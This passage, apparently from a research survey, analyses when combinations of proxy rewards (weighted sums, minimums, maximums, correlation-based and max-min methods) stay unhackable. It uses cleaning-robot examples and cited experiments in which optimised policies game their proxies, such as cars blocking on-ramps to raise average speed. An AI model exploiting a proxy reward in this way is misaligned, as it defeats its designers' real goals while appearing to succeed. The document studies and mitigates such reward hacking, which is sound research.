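|---|---|---|---|---|
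| Attic and bedroom with probability 0.9 each, kitchen and hall always | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen and hall never | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No other rule for combining the two returns can fix this, unless it gives every policy the same score. Take two ways of cleaning the attic and bedroom that the rule scores differently. Pair the higher-scoring one with never cleaning the kitchen or hall, and the lower-scoring one with always cleaning both. The rule scores the first policy higher, but the second gains 2 from the kitchen and hall. The first can make up for that only if it always cleans the attic and bedroom and the second never cleans either. In that case, any third way of cleaning the attic and bedroom scores differently from at least one of the original two, and applying the same construction to that pair gives a strict reversal.

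Farkas' lemma gives a direction v that lowers the true return without lowering either proxy. The point in the proxies' cone nearest to [1,1,1,1] is [1,1,0,0], so v = [0,0,−1,−1], which means cleaning the kitchen and hall less often. Adding more proxies for the attic and bedroom would not change this direction.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves an approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose that switching to a policy that every proxy ranks at least as high never lowers the true return by more than ε. Then some nonnegative weighted sum of the proxies, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the true return for every policy. In the four-room house, the largest such drop comes from abandoning the kitchen and hall, so ε = 2. The return for the attic and bedroom, plus 1, is never more than 1 from the true return. The sum remains hackable, but with these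 weights, switching to a policy that raises it can't lower the true return by more than 2.

The robot in this example can clean every room without limit, so it has no incentive to neglect the kitchen, even though the combined scores are hackable. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when attributes compete for limited resources. Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

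The proxy covers revenue and engagement quality. As optimisation proceeds, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. The same happens for every other pair of attributes. The constraint explains why. Splitting the resources equally gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. The end points for proxies on revenue and engagement quality are all lower:

| What the system maximises | Revenue | Quality | Diversity and well-being | True utility |
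|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 each | 14.1 |
| Minimum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 each | 14.1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0 | 0 each | 10 |

In the last row, the system could equally well put everything into quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results for proxies that are continuous and increase strictly with each attribute they include. If optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Under a further condition, optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Weighted sums with positive weights meet the requirements on the proxy. A minimum or maximum does not, because raising one attribute may leave it unchanged. The theorems therefore do not cover minimums or maximums, although both fail in the example.

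*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to that paper, explains the further condition that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to happen when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last. Suppose a robot has enough battery to clean only two of four equally valued rooms. Maximising the two proxies makes it abandon the kitchen and hall, but it still cleans two rooms, so it loses nothing compared with any other use of the battery. If repeated cleaning of the same room had diminishing value, maximising the same proxies could lose a great deal.

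Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider keeping the omitted attributes fixed, so that gains on a suitable proxy are true gains. In the four-room house, this means considering only policies that clean the kitchen and hall at a fixed rate. The true return is then the attic and bedroom returns plus a constant, so an equally weighted sum of those two returns is unhackable. This works because the policies are restricted, and the designer still has to know which attributes to hold fixed.

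### Demski and Armstrong on averages and minimums

AI safety researchers have debated a closely related proposal, in which a system uncertain about its goal maximises an average over several candidate goals. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that including all the designer's uncertainty in the objective would avoid the usual failures of optimising a proxy.

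In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point per turn and 100 for running over a baby. The designers also care about some of the other objects on the grid, but did not list them. The robot learns that people typically value about one type of object in six and that the penalty for running over a valued object should be 10 points. It then takes a route that crosses two unknown objects, with an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. If it instead learns that people value one type in three, it takes a longer route that crosses only one.

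Abram Demski replies in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that if each candidate goal is somewhat wrong and unsafe to optimise, a weighted mixture of them is also a somewhat wrong goal, and he asks why it should be safe. The mixture might withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees that as a difference of degree. Even if the true goal is among the candidates, the system may sacrifice it completely to satisfy the others, unless the true goal has more than half of the weight.

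A short calculation supports the figure of one half. Suppose each candidate's utility ranges from 0 to 1, and the true one has weight w. An outcome that is best for the true utility scores at least w, while an outcome with a true utility of 0 scores at most 1 − w, so the second can't score highest if w is above one half. More precisely, the highest-scoring outcome has a true utility of at least (2w − 1)/w, which is 1/3 when w = 0.6 and about 0.89 when w = 0.9.

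In the comments, Armstrong agrees that the true goal must be among the candidates, but objects that the figure of one half depends on the true utility being roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable sharply reduces utility, the mixture will tend to protect that variable. Demski answers that further assumptions are needed, using the example of a system that assigns equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. If an object that serves as both is less efficient than either, the system will make only one of the two and ignore the other goal.

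The derivations mostly support Demski. On the set of all stochastic policies, a mixture of hackable rewards is almost always hackable, even if the mixture also includes the true reward. For example, giving the true reward a weight of 0.9 and [1,0,0] a weight of 0.1 yields [1,0.9,0.9], which is hackable. The steep losses Armstrong describes can reduce the damage, but they do not remove the problem, because a return is linear in visit counts even when the reward is highly non-linear in resources. Demski's intuition has exceptions. Each of the three room proxies is unsafe to optimise separately, but their errors cancel exactly when they are combined with equal weights.

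Armstrong's grid robot illustrates the usual case. Averaging over which of the six types people value gives every unknown object an expected penalty of about 1.67. If people value only vases, switching from a route that crosses two worthless objects to an equally long route that crosses one vase raises the average score by about 1.67 but lowers the true score by 10. The average can still be the best choice given what the robot knows. Armstrong aims for good expected performance under well-judged uncertainty, which is different from never ranking two policies in the wrong order.

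Armstrong later argues for averaging the candidates rather than maximising their minimum, which is the more cautious practice. Suppose that only one of a trillion trillion variables is essential, and nobody knows which. A system that maximises the minimum treats every variable as essential and won't risk any of them. If one has already failed, the system will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. An average can take account of how likely each variable is to matter. More generally, Armstrong argues that anyone who prefers a minimum needs a reason to expect it to work, and could use that reason to build a better average. Armstrong describes this argument as not fully proven.

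If a minimum of proxy returns is non-trivial and unhackable, then at least one of the proxies is provably equivalent to the true reward. The designer can find such a proxy without knowing the true reward, because any non-trivial proxy that is lowest throughout an open region must be equivalent to it. A weighted sum that gives this proxy all the weight ranks every pair of policies correctly, which the minimum may not do if it is constant over some region.

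The argument does not hold when the minimum is used to guarantee a certain return whichever candidate is correct. In the earlier example with rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), the minimum ranks a fair coin flip between the first two actions well above either action alone, while no weighted average ranks the coin flip above both. An average could produce this ranking only if it used something other than fixed weights on the original proxies.

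## How much finite and deterministic policy sets help

Combining hackable proxies more often produces an unhackable one if the robot can only clean a room or skip it. Many inexact weightings are unhackable in that case, but their share falls quickly as the number of policies grows.

### One proxy for each room

The room proxies [1,0,0], [0,1,0] and [0,0,1] are each hackable even on the robot's eight deterministic policies. By the condition given earlier, their weighted sum [w₁,w₂,w₃] is unhackable against [1,1,1] exactly when no weight exceeds half the sum of the weights.

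A quarter of all convex weightings meet this condition. The weightings form a triangle, with all the weight on one room at each corner. Those that give the attic more than half the weight form a smaller triangle at the attic's corner, with sides half as long and a quarter of the area. Matching triangles at the bedroom and kitchen corners exclude another quarter each. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which fail on stochastic policies, now pass, and so do 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Weights of 3, 1 and 1 still fail, because the attic gets 60 per cent of the total.

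The minimum, median and maximum of the three returns also become unhackable:

| Rooms cleaned | Number of policies | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No score falls as the robot cleans more rooms. But the minimum and maximum each give seven of the eight policies the same score, so they provide almost no guidance. A robot that cleans two rooms scores no higher under the minimum than one that cleans none, and cleaning a second room adds nothing to the score under the maximum.

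If the true reward has no negative values, no policy is better than cleaning everything or worse than cleaning nothing, so the minimum and maximum are both unhackable here. The median distinguishes more policies, but it can be hacked. If the true reward is [3,1,1], switching from cleaning only the attic to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen raises the median from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.

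A minimum can be more useful if the designer first subtracts a threshold from each return. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a world with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each state. They show that no single reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones with two rewards. One reward gives 1 for the second action, and its return must be at least 2. The other gives −1 for the same action, and its return must be at least −8. With γ = 0.9, let n be the discounted number of times a policy takes the second action. Subtracting each threshold from its return and taking the minimum gives min(n − 2, 8 − n). This is −2 for the two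 unacceptable policies, which have n = 0 and n = 10, and at least 0 for the two acceptable policies, which have n between 2 and 8.

Miura proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. Each deterministic policy's visit counts form a corner of the set of possible visit counts, so one threshold on one reward can separate it from the rest. The construction may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and the designer has to know which policies those are.

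### Finding weights with a linear programme

For a weighted sum on any finite policy set, the designer can look for suitable weights as follows:

1. List the policies and calculate each one's return under every proxy.
2. Find every pair of policies with J(π) > J(π′), where J is the true return. For each pair, write the inequality

   w₁[J₁(π) − J₁(π′)] + … + wₖ[Jₖ(π) − Jₖ(π′)] ≥ 0.

3. Require the weights to be zero or positive and to sum to one.
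4. Among the weights that satisfy all these conditions, find those that make the total of the left-hand sides as large as possible. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves.

If no weights satisfy the conditions, every weighted sum with nonnegative weights is hackable. If the largest total is zero, the only sums that pass are trivial. Otherwise, the solution's weights give an unhackable, non-trivial sum. The test uses only the order of the true returns.

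For the robot and the true reward [1,1,1], 22 of the 28 policy pairs have different true returns. Comparing "bedroom and kitchen" with "attic" gives w₂ + w₃ − w₁ ≥ 0, and the other rooms give two similar inequalities. The inequalities from the remaining 19 pairs hold for all nonnegative weights.

Abel and colleagues use a similar linear programme to construct a reward that reproduces a given ordering of policies. They require each better policy's value to exceed the worse one's by at least ε, which rules out the trivial reward. A designer can do the same with weights, replacing the 0 in each inequality with ε and making ε as large as possible. For the robot, the largest margin is 1/3, and only equal weights achieve it. Requiring a positive margin would exclude some unhackable proxies, such as [1,1,0], because they turn strict preferences into ties.

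When no nonnegative weights work, you can always show this with a lottery over policy changes that each raise the true return but on average lower every proxy's return. Take the earlier four-room house, with proxies for the attic and bedroom only. Switching from the attic alone to the kitchen and hall raises the true return from 1 to 2 but lowers the attic proxy by 1. Switching from the bedroom alone does the same to the bedroom proxy. Choosing between these two switches by a coin toss lowers each proxy by 0.5 on average, so any weighting of the two proxies penalises at least one of the switches.

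Theorem 2 still guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists for this house. One example is [1,1,1,0], but no combination of the attic and bedroom proxies produces it. The theorem covers all possible rewards, whereas a designer can combine only the available proxies.

### Several candidate true rewards

A designer who is unsure which of several candidate rewards is the true one can write the inequalities for each candidate and solve them together. Any weights that satisfy them all give an unhackable proxy, whichever candidate is correct.

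As noted earlier, [1,1,1] is unhackable against [1,1.5,2], so equal weights on the three room proxies work if the true reward is either of these. The inequalities for both candidates reduce to

0 ≤ w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₃ ≤ w₁ + w₂.

One in 24 convex weightings satisfies this condition, compared with one in four for [1,1,1] alone. Equal weights only just satisfy it, because if the attic's weight is slightly higher than the bedroom's, the combination ranks the attic first, which is wrong if the true reward is [1,1.5,2]. The weighting with the largest margin is 2, 3 and 4, which is proportional to [1,1.5,2]. That reward never contradicts [1,1,1], and it distinguishes between rooms that are tied under [1,1,1].

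Pooling also resolves the earlier choice between [1,1,1] and [3,1,1]. On the eight deterministic policies, [2,1,1] is unhackable against both because it gives the attic the same value as the bedroom and kitchen combined. It therefore provides no guidance on the comparison where the candidates disagree.

Some sets of candidates leave no solution. If the candidates are [3,1,1], [1,3,1] and [1,1,3], each room's weight must be at least the sum of the other two, which is impossible unless all the weights are zero.

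Abel and colleagues pool constraints in the same way to design one reward for several environments with the same states and actions. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment even though no single reward works in all of them.

### How the tolerance shrinks with more rooms

Skalse and colleagues see no obvious simple rule that avoids comparing sets of rooms, but one exists when all the rooms are equally valuable, their number N is odd, and the proxy has no negative values.

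The proxy is then hackable if some set of rooms scores higher than a larger set. Rooms in both sets cancel, so it is enough to compare the k rooms with the highest proxy rewards to the k + 1 rooms with the lowest. Increasing k adds a room to each set, and the room added to the smaller set has at least as high a proxy reward as the other. The strictest comparison therefore has the largest k, (N − 1)/2, which uses every room. So the proxy is unhackable exactly when its (N − 1)/2 largest rewards make up no more than half the total.

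Suppose the proxy gives 1 + d to (N − 1)/2 rooms and 1 − d to the rest, with d between 0 and 1. It is unhackable if

(N − 1)/2 · (1 + d) ≤ (N + 1)/2 · (1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≤ 1/N. With 101 rooms, an error of 1 per cent is already too large: 50 overvalued rooms score 50.5, while 51 undervalued rooms score 50.49.

The share of convex weightings that pass falls much faster:

| Rooms | Deterministic policies | Largest allowed d | Share of weightings that pass |
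|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1/3 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/5 | 1 in 96 |
| 7 | 128 | 1/7 | about 1 in 5,500 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1/11 | about 1 in 99 million |

To calculate these shares, draw an independent exponential random number for each room and divide each by their total, which makes all convex weightings equally likely. In order from largest to smallest, the k-th number before division has the same distribution as Zₖ/k + … + Z_N/N, where Z₁, …, Z_N are also independent exponential numbers with mean 1, and the same Z's serve for every k. For five rooms, the condition becomes

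Z₅/10 ≥ Z₁/2 + Z₂/2 + Z₃/6,

which has probability 1/6 × 1/6 × 3/8 = 1/96.

Some large errors remain harmless. With any number of equally valuable rooms, a proxy that leaves out one room and values the others correctly is unhackable, for the same reason that [1,1,0] is unhackable with three rooms. But small errors spread over many rooms can add up to more than the value of one room.

### Why the true ordering is hard to get

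A small environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, which form about 550 billion pairs. Sorting the policies by true return makes the linear programme smaller. If the returns are all different, each policy only needs to be compared with the next one in the order, which takes about a million inequalities. If there are ties, the programme can include a variable for a boundary score between each level of true return and the next, and two inequalities per policy are then enough. Even listing the policies soon becomes impractical, though, because 20 states with four actions give about 1.1 trillion.

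Abel and colleagues give a shortcut for a designer who only wants acceptable policies to rank above unacceptable ones. The designer only has to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, meaning those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. This works because any policy that is not optimal can reach an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in one state, and an unacceptable policy must pass through one of these neighbours. In the ten-state example, each policy has only 30 neighbours. The shortcut does not guarantee the right order within either group, so it does not establish unhackability against a true reward that also ranks policies within the groups.

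A larger difficulty is that the test requires the true ordering of policies, which the proxies were supposed to replace. A designer who knew that ordering could choose the best policy directly. Partial knowledge of the ordering can still rule out bad weights. Knowing only that cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is better than cleaning the attic alone excludes the quarter of weightings that give the attic more than half of the total weight. The two similar comparisons for the other rooms each exclude another quarter, leaving exactly the unhackable set for [1,1,1]. In larger environments, a weighting that agrees with all the known comparisons may still reverse an unknown one.

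The proxy returns can also be wrong if the designer calculates them in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a bound on this error for rewards between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the simulator misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability over next states, a policy's return can be wrong by up to about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a million policies have different returns on that scale, the average gap between neighbouring returns is about 0.00001. A simulator that seems accurate can therefore put many policies in the wrong order.

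### When policies include some randomness

Weights that pass on deterministic policies can fail if the robot explores by acting at random. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the robot explores less as training goes on:

| Policy | True return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Early: kitchen 80 per cent of the time, otherwise a random set of rooms | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| Late: attic always | 1 | 0.40 |

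Moving from the early policy to the late one raises the score but lowers the true return.

A constant amount of exploration does no harm in this example, because it shrinks all differences between policies by the same factor. With several steps, even constant exploration can cause hacking, because a random action changes which states come next. In the earlier environment with two states, the proxy with rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1 gives "go to 0" and "stay" the same return. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 3, 1.6 and 1.2. The proxy is unhackable on the four deterministic policies, but not if every policy takes the wrong action 5 per cent of the time:

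| Policy | True return, no mistakes | Proxy return, no mistakes | True return, 5% mistakes | Proxy return, 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Stay | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.20 |

The mistakes break the proxy's tie in the wrong direction. If the true reward has no ties, weights with a positive margin still give an unhackable combination when the constant rate of mistakes is small enough, since returns change continuously with the action probabilities. But if the policy set includes every small change to those probabilities, Theorem 1 applies, and the combination is hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward. The same concern applies to language models, because they normally sample their responses at random and training changes the probabilities gradually.

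### When the choice really is finite

Joar Skalse, first author on the 2022 paper, thinks the result for finite sets is unlikely to be very helpful in practice. On a finite set, a designer can change any reward slightly and get an unhackable proxy, but that proxy is almost the same as the true reward.

For the robot with three rooms, this understates the gain, since [1,1,0] is unhackable even though it gives one room no weight, and a quarter of all weightings are unhackable. The calculations for more rooms support Skalse's view. Omitting one room is still safe, but a designer with only rough estimates of many rooms' values has almost no chance of finding unhackable weights.

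Finite sets are more useful when the designer has a short list to choose from. For example, a developer may save 20 versions of a model during training and release one. The policy set then contains only 20 policies, which form 190 pairs, even if each version acts at random. Another example is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates several answers to a prompt and a scoring rule selects one. With 16 answers there are 120 pairs. The selection is a single deterministic decision, so taking the minimum of each answer's scores is the same as taking the minimum of its returns.

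In either case, an unhackable score always puts the best option first or in a tie for first, because scoring a worse option higher would reverse their true order. People then need to examine only the options with the highest score, so the work saved depends on the number of ties. If a minimum gives every option the same score, people still have to examine all of them.

But the list of options usually changes, because new prompts produce new answers and another training run produces new versions of the model. Weights that ranked the old options correctly may rank the new ones incorrectly, so we can use past comparisons to rule out weights, but not to guarantee that the remaining ones will rank future options correctly.

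One response is to keep adding comparisons as training produces new behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a single proxy this way, keeping the preferences from all earlier rounds. They tested the method on simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small grid world, with preferences generated from the true reward. In all four, it produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. The experiments suggest that a small, growing set of comparisons can improve training even when it can't rule out hacking in behaviour the comparisons don't cover.

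## Judging a combination by a weaker standard

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", since a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small or unlikely it is. Their main objection is to the definition's symmetry. A complex behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy, even though optimising the proxy would rarely lead to it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. More proxies pass under weaker standards, and the best rule for combining proxies depends on the standard.

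### Ignoring small reversals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes a tolerance for world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. Two models conflict only if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and both gaps exceed a threshold ε. The same idea works for rewards. A score M is ε-hackable against the true return J if the policy set contains π and π′ with

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and M(π′) − M(π) > ε.

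Setting ε to 0 gives the original definition, while a positive ε allows useful proxies even on stochastic policies. A policy change that raises the return of the robot's proxy [1,1,0] by g can lower the true return by at most 1 − g, because the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. The gain and the loss can't both exceed 0.5, so the proxy is unhackable at ε = 0.5.

Convex combinations, minimums and maximums of returns preserve this property, by a small change to the proof for the strict definition:

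1. Suppose every proxy is ε-unhackable, and take two policies with J(π) − J(π′) > ε.
2. No proxy ranks π′ above π by more than ε, so Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) + ε for every i.
3. Adding ε to every input adds exactly ε to the minimum, the maximum or a convex combination. None of these rules falls when its inputs rise, so M(π′) ≤ M(π) + ε.

Step 3 can fail for weights that sum to more than one. If the weights sum to W, adding ε to every input adds Wε to the output. For example, the proxy [1,0,0] is unhackable at ε = 1, because its return never changes by more than 1. Adding two copies of it gives [2,0,0]. Switching from always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, and doing so only two-thirds of the time, raises this sum by 1.33 and lowers the true return by 1.33.

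The table gives the smallest ε at which each combination is unhackable on all stochastic policies, with a true reward of [1,1,1].

| Score | Proxies [1,1,0] and [0,1,1] | The three room proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Each proxy alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal average | 0.33 | 0 |
| Minimum of returns | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum of returns | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average gains most in both cases because the proxies' errors partly or wholly cancel. The per-step minimum doesn't guarantee this cancellation. For the first two proxies, the minimum is [0,1,0], which needs ε = 1, twice as much as either proxy.

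The tolerance depends on the proxy's units. Dividing [1,1,0] by 100 makes it unhackable at ε = 0.02, because its return never changes by more than that, but optimising it is no safer. Skalse and colleagues suggest a version without this weakness, in which only the true gap has to exceed ε. The strict proof carries over to this version for every non-decreasing rule, whatever the weights sum to. This version is harder to satisfy. The proxy [1,1,0] now needs ε = 1, because a tiny gain on the proxy can accompany the loss of nearly the whole kitchen.

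They also suggest counting misordered pairs of policies, which requires assumptions about which policies training is likely to reach. Whenever a non-decreasing combination of returns misorders a pair, at least one proxy misorders it too. So if each of three proxies misorders 1 per cent of pairs, the combination misorders at most 3 per cent. The combination can misorder more pairs than any single proxy does, because a minimum may reproduce different mistakes from each proxy.

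A designer can also bound the errors in the estimated returns. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a method for deciding whether to learn from a new experience by comparing the policies that would result with and without it. If the estimated return of each policy is within ε of the truth, accepting the experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε. According to the paper, the loss should usually be smaller because the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. If several estimates of a policy's return are each within ε of the truth, so are their minimum, maximum and convex combinations, because these all lie between the lowest and highest estimates.

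If every proxy reward is within η of the true reward for every state and action, even their per-step minimum stays within η. Its return is within ε = η/(1 − γ) of the true return, which makes it unhackable at that ε. This ε is 10η for γ = 0.9 and 100η for γ = 0.99. The effect of errors in a world model grows faster with γ. For the simulator errors described earlier, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives approximate limits of 100δ and 10,000δ at the same two values of γ, where δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces.

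### Correlation with the true reward

A uniform bound on errors is often unrealistic. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find that in many realistic cases a proxy is badly wrong in a few states. They argue that designers choose proxies that work for a familiar range of behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, and base their definition on that idea.

A proxy is r-correlated if its rewards have a correlation of r > 0 with the true rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would consider a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward.

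Averaging raises the correlation. Standardise k proxies so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Suppose that each has correlation r with the true reward, and each pair of proxies has correlation c. The covariance of their average with the standardised true reward is r. The variance of the average is

[k + k(k − 1)c]/k² = [1 + (k − 1)c]/k.

Dividing r by the square root of this variance gives the correlation of the average with the true reward:

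r · √(k/(1 + (k − 1)c)).

This is an established result in the theory of psychological tests, where researchers combine several test scores to predict an outcome. The R documentation for *composite_r_scalar*, a function for such calculations, cites a 1981 textbook by Ghiselli, Campbell and Zedeck.

| Number of proxies, each with r = 0.6 | c = 0.36 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
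| 4 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.72 |

When c = 0.36, which is r², the proxies share only the true reward, so their errors average out. When c = 0.7, they also share some errors, which adding more similar proxies will not remove.

A per-step minimum or maximum usually gains less than an average. If the proxies and the true reward are jointly normal, the minimum has the same covariance with the true reward as the average does, but a larger variance. For four proxies with r = 0.6, the minimum's correlation with the true reward is 0.73 when c = 0.36, compared with 0.83 for the average. When c = 0.7, the correlations are 0.65 and 0.68. By symmetry, the maximum has the same correlations as the minimum.

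A higher correlation still does not guarantee that the combination ranks policies correctly. It is an average over what the reference policy does, so rare actions barely affect it and actions that the policy never takes do not affect it at all. Optimisation can make a rare action common. In this example, a policy makes a single choice among four actions:

| Action | Share under reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
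|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 30% | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Compromise | 1% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor | 39% | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Correlation with true reward | | | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Optimising proxy A leads to the first action and optimising proxy B leads to the second, each with a true return of 1. The average has a much higher correlation than either proxy, but optimising it leads to the compromise, which has a true return of 0. This is below the reference policy's 0.6, so averaging two proxies that were safe by this standard has caused reward hacking. The minimum fails in the same way.

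The maximum of returns preserves safety by this standard. Its best policy is always the best policy for one of the proxies, so if optimising each proxy alone never does worse than the reference policy, neither does optimising the maximum. The average gains most in correlation, but only the maximum preserves this guarantee. The guarantee can fail if even one proxy is hackable, because a proxy with large rewards can determine the maximum.

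Correlation can also make a good proxy look bad, because potential shaping can leave a proxy equivalent to the true reward but only weakly correlated with it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and on a language model. The proxies correlated with the true reward in all five, but optimising them without restraint always gave a lower true return than the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The language model's true score, measured by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

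Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for visiting states and actions more often than the reference policy does. The penalty needed is proportional to √(1 − r²), so raising r from 0.6 to 0.83 by averaging reduces the penalty by about 30 per cent if the proxy's spread stays the same. With the best penalty setting, the true return exceeded the reference policy's in every environment.

### The worst reward consistent with the proxy

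Liu and colleagues instead maximise the return under the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Let p be the policy's average standardised proxy reward. Let χ² measure how far the policy's visits differ from the reference policy's: divide one set of visit frequencies by the other, subtract 1, and average the squares under the reference policy. The worst possible change in average reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

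r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

The first term is the part of the change that the proxy accounts for. The second covers everything else about the new behaviour, where the correlation allows the true reward to change in the opposite direction.

In the four-action example, always choosing the compromise has p = 1.09 and χ² = 99. With the average's correlation of 0.97, the formula gives −1.22, exactly the drop in true return. For a coin toss between the first two actions, it gives +0.73, so the method ranks the coin toss higher even though its average proxy reward is lower.

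Liu and colleagues compared this method with ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty method, in the same five environments. The worst-case figures below are in standard deviations under the reference policy, and the true returns are in each environment's own units.

| Environment | r | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True return, reference | True return, ORPO | True return, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
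| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomato watering | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The max-min method optimises the worst case, and its worst case is better than ORPO's in all five environments. Its true return is higher than ORPO's in two environments and lower in three. But it exceeds the reference policy in all five, while ORPO falls below the reference policy in the pandemic simulation. Some of the difference between the methods comes from how thoroughly each trains the network that estimates χ². When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's network for longer, ORPO's worst case in the tomato task improved to −1.09, which is better than max-min's.

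The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Of the values between 0.1 and 0.8 that Liu and colleagues tried in the traffic simulation, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a higher true return than the reference policy. The method is too cautious when r is low and relies too much on the proxy when r is high. They chose r by the worst-case score, which does not require knowing the true reward.

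For a designer with a fixed list of proxies, the minimum of returns gains most by a worst-case standard, especially if it measures each proxy's improvement over the reference policy:

min over i of [Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_ref)].

The reference policy scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0, which means it does at least as well as the reference under every proxy. So if the true reward is equivalent to some weighted sum of the proxies with nonnegative weights, the best policy's true return is no lower than the reference policy's, even if nobody knows the weights.

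A weighted sum with the wrong weights lacks this guarantee. Suppose a robot can clean either the bedroom and kitchen, as the reference policy does, or only the attic. If the attic proxy has a weight of 3 and the other two room proxies have weights of 1, the weighted sum is higher for the attic, but switching to it lowers the true return from 2 to 1. The minimum keeps the reference policy, because switching would lower the bedroom and kitchen scores. The minimum can't help in the four-action example, where the compromise scores higher than the reference policy on both proxies but not on the true reward.

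Averaging is still useful for preparing the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest building a better proxy with other methods and then applying their max-min method to it. In their language-model test, an ensemble of reward models without the max-min method improved the true score only from 15.97 to 16.12.

### Testing only two policies

The least demanding test compares just the optimised policy with the reference policy, as in the repair guarantee of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Their proof compares regret, here the amount by which the actions in a run fall short of the best available ones:

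1. Every run of the optimised policy has zero regret under the repaired reward, so it does at least as well as any run of the reference policy.
2. The repaired reward agrees with every recorded preference, and people have compared every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other. The same ranking therefore holds under the true reward.
3. Averaging over runs, the optimised policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

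The experiments did not meet the proof's conditions, because the simulated preferences contained some noise and depended on total reward instead of regret. In the grid world, performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise setting, a change that makes a comparison that was right 90 per cent of the time right only 75 per cent.

What passing the weaker standard guarantees also depends on the reference policy. The repair method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a sensible one, because it uses the reference mainly as a contrast. But with a random reference, passing guarantees only that the optimised policy is no worse than a random one.

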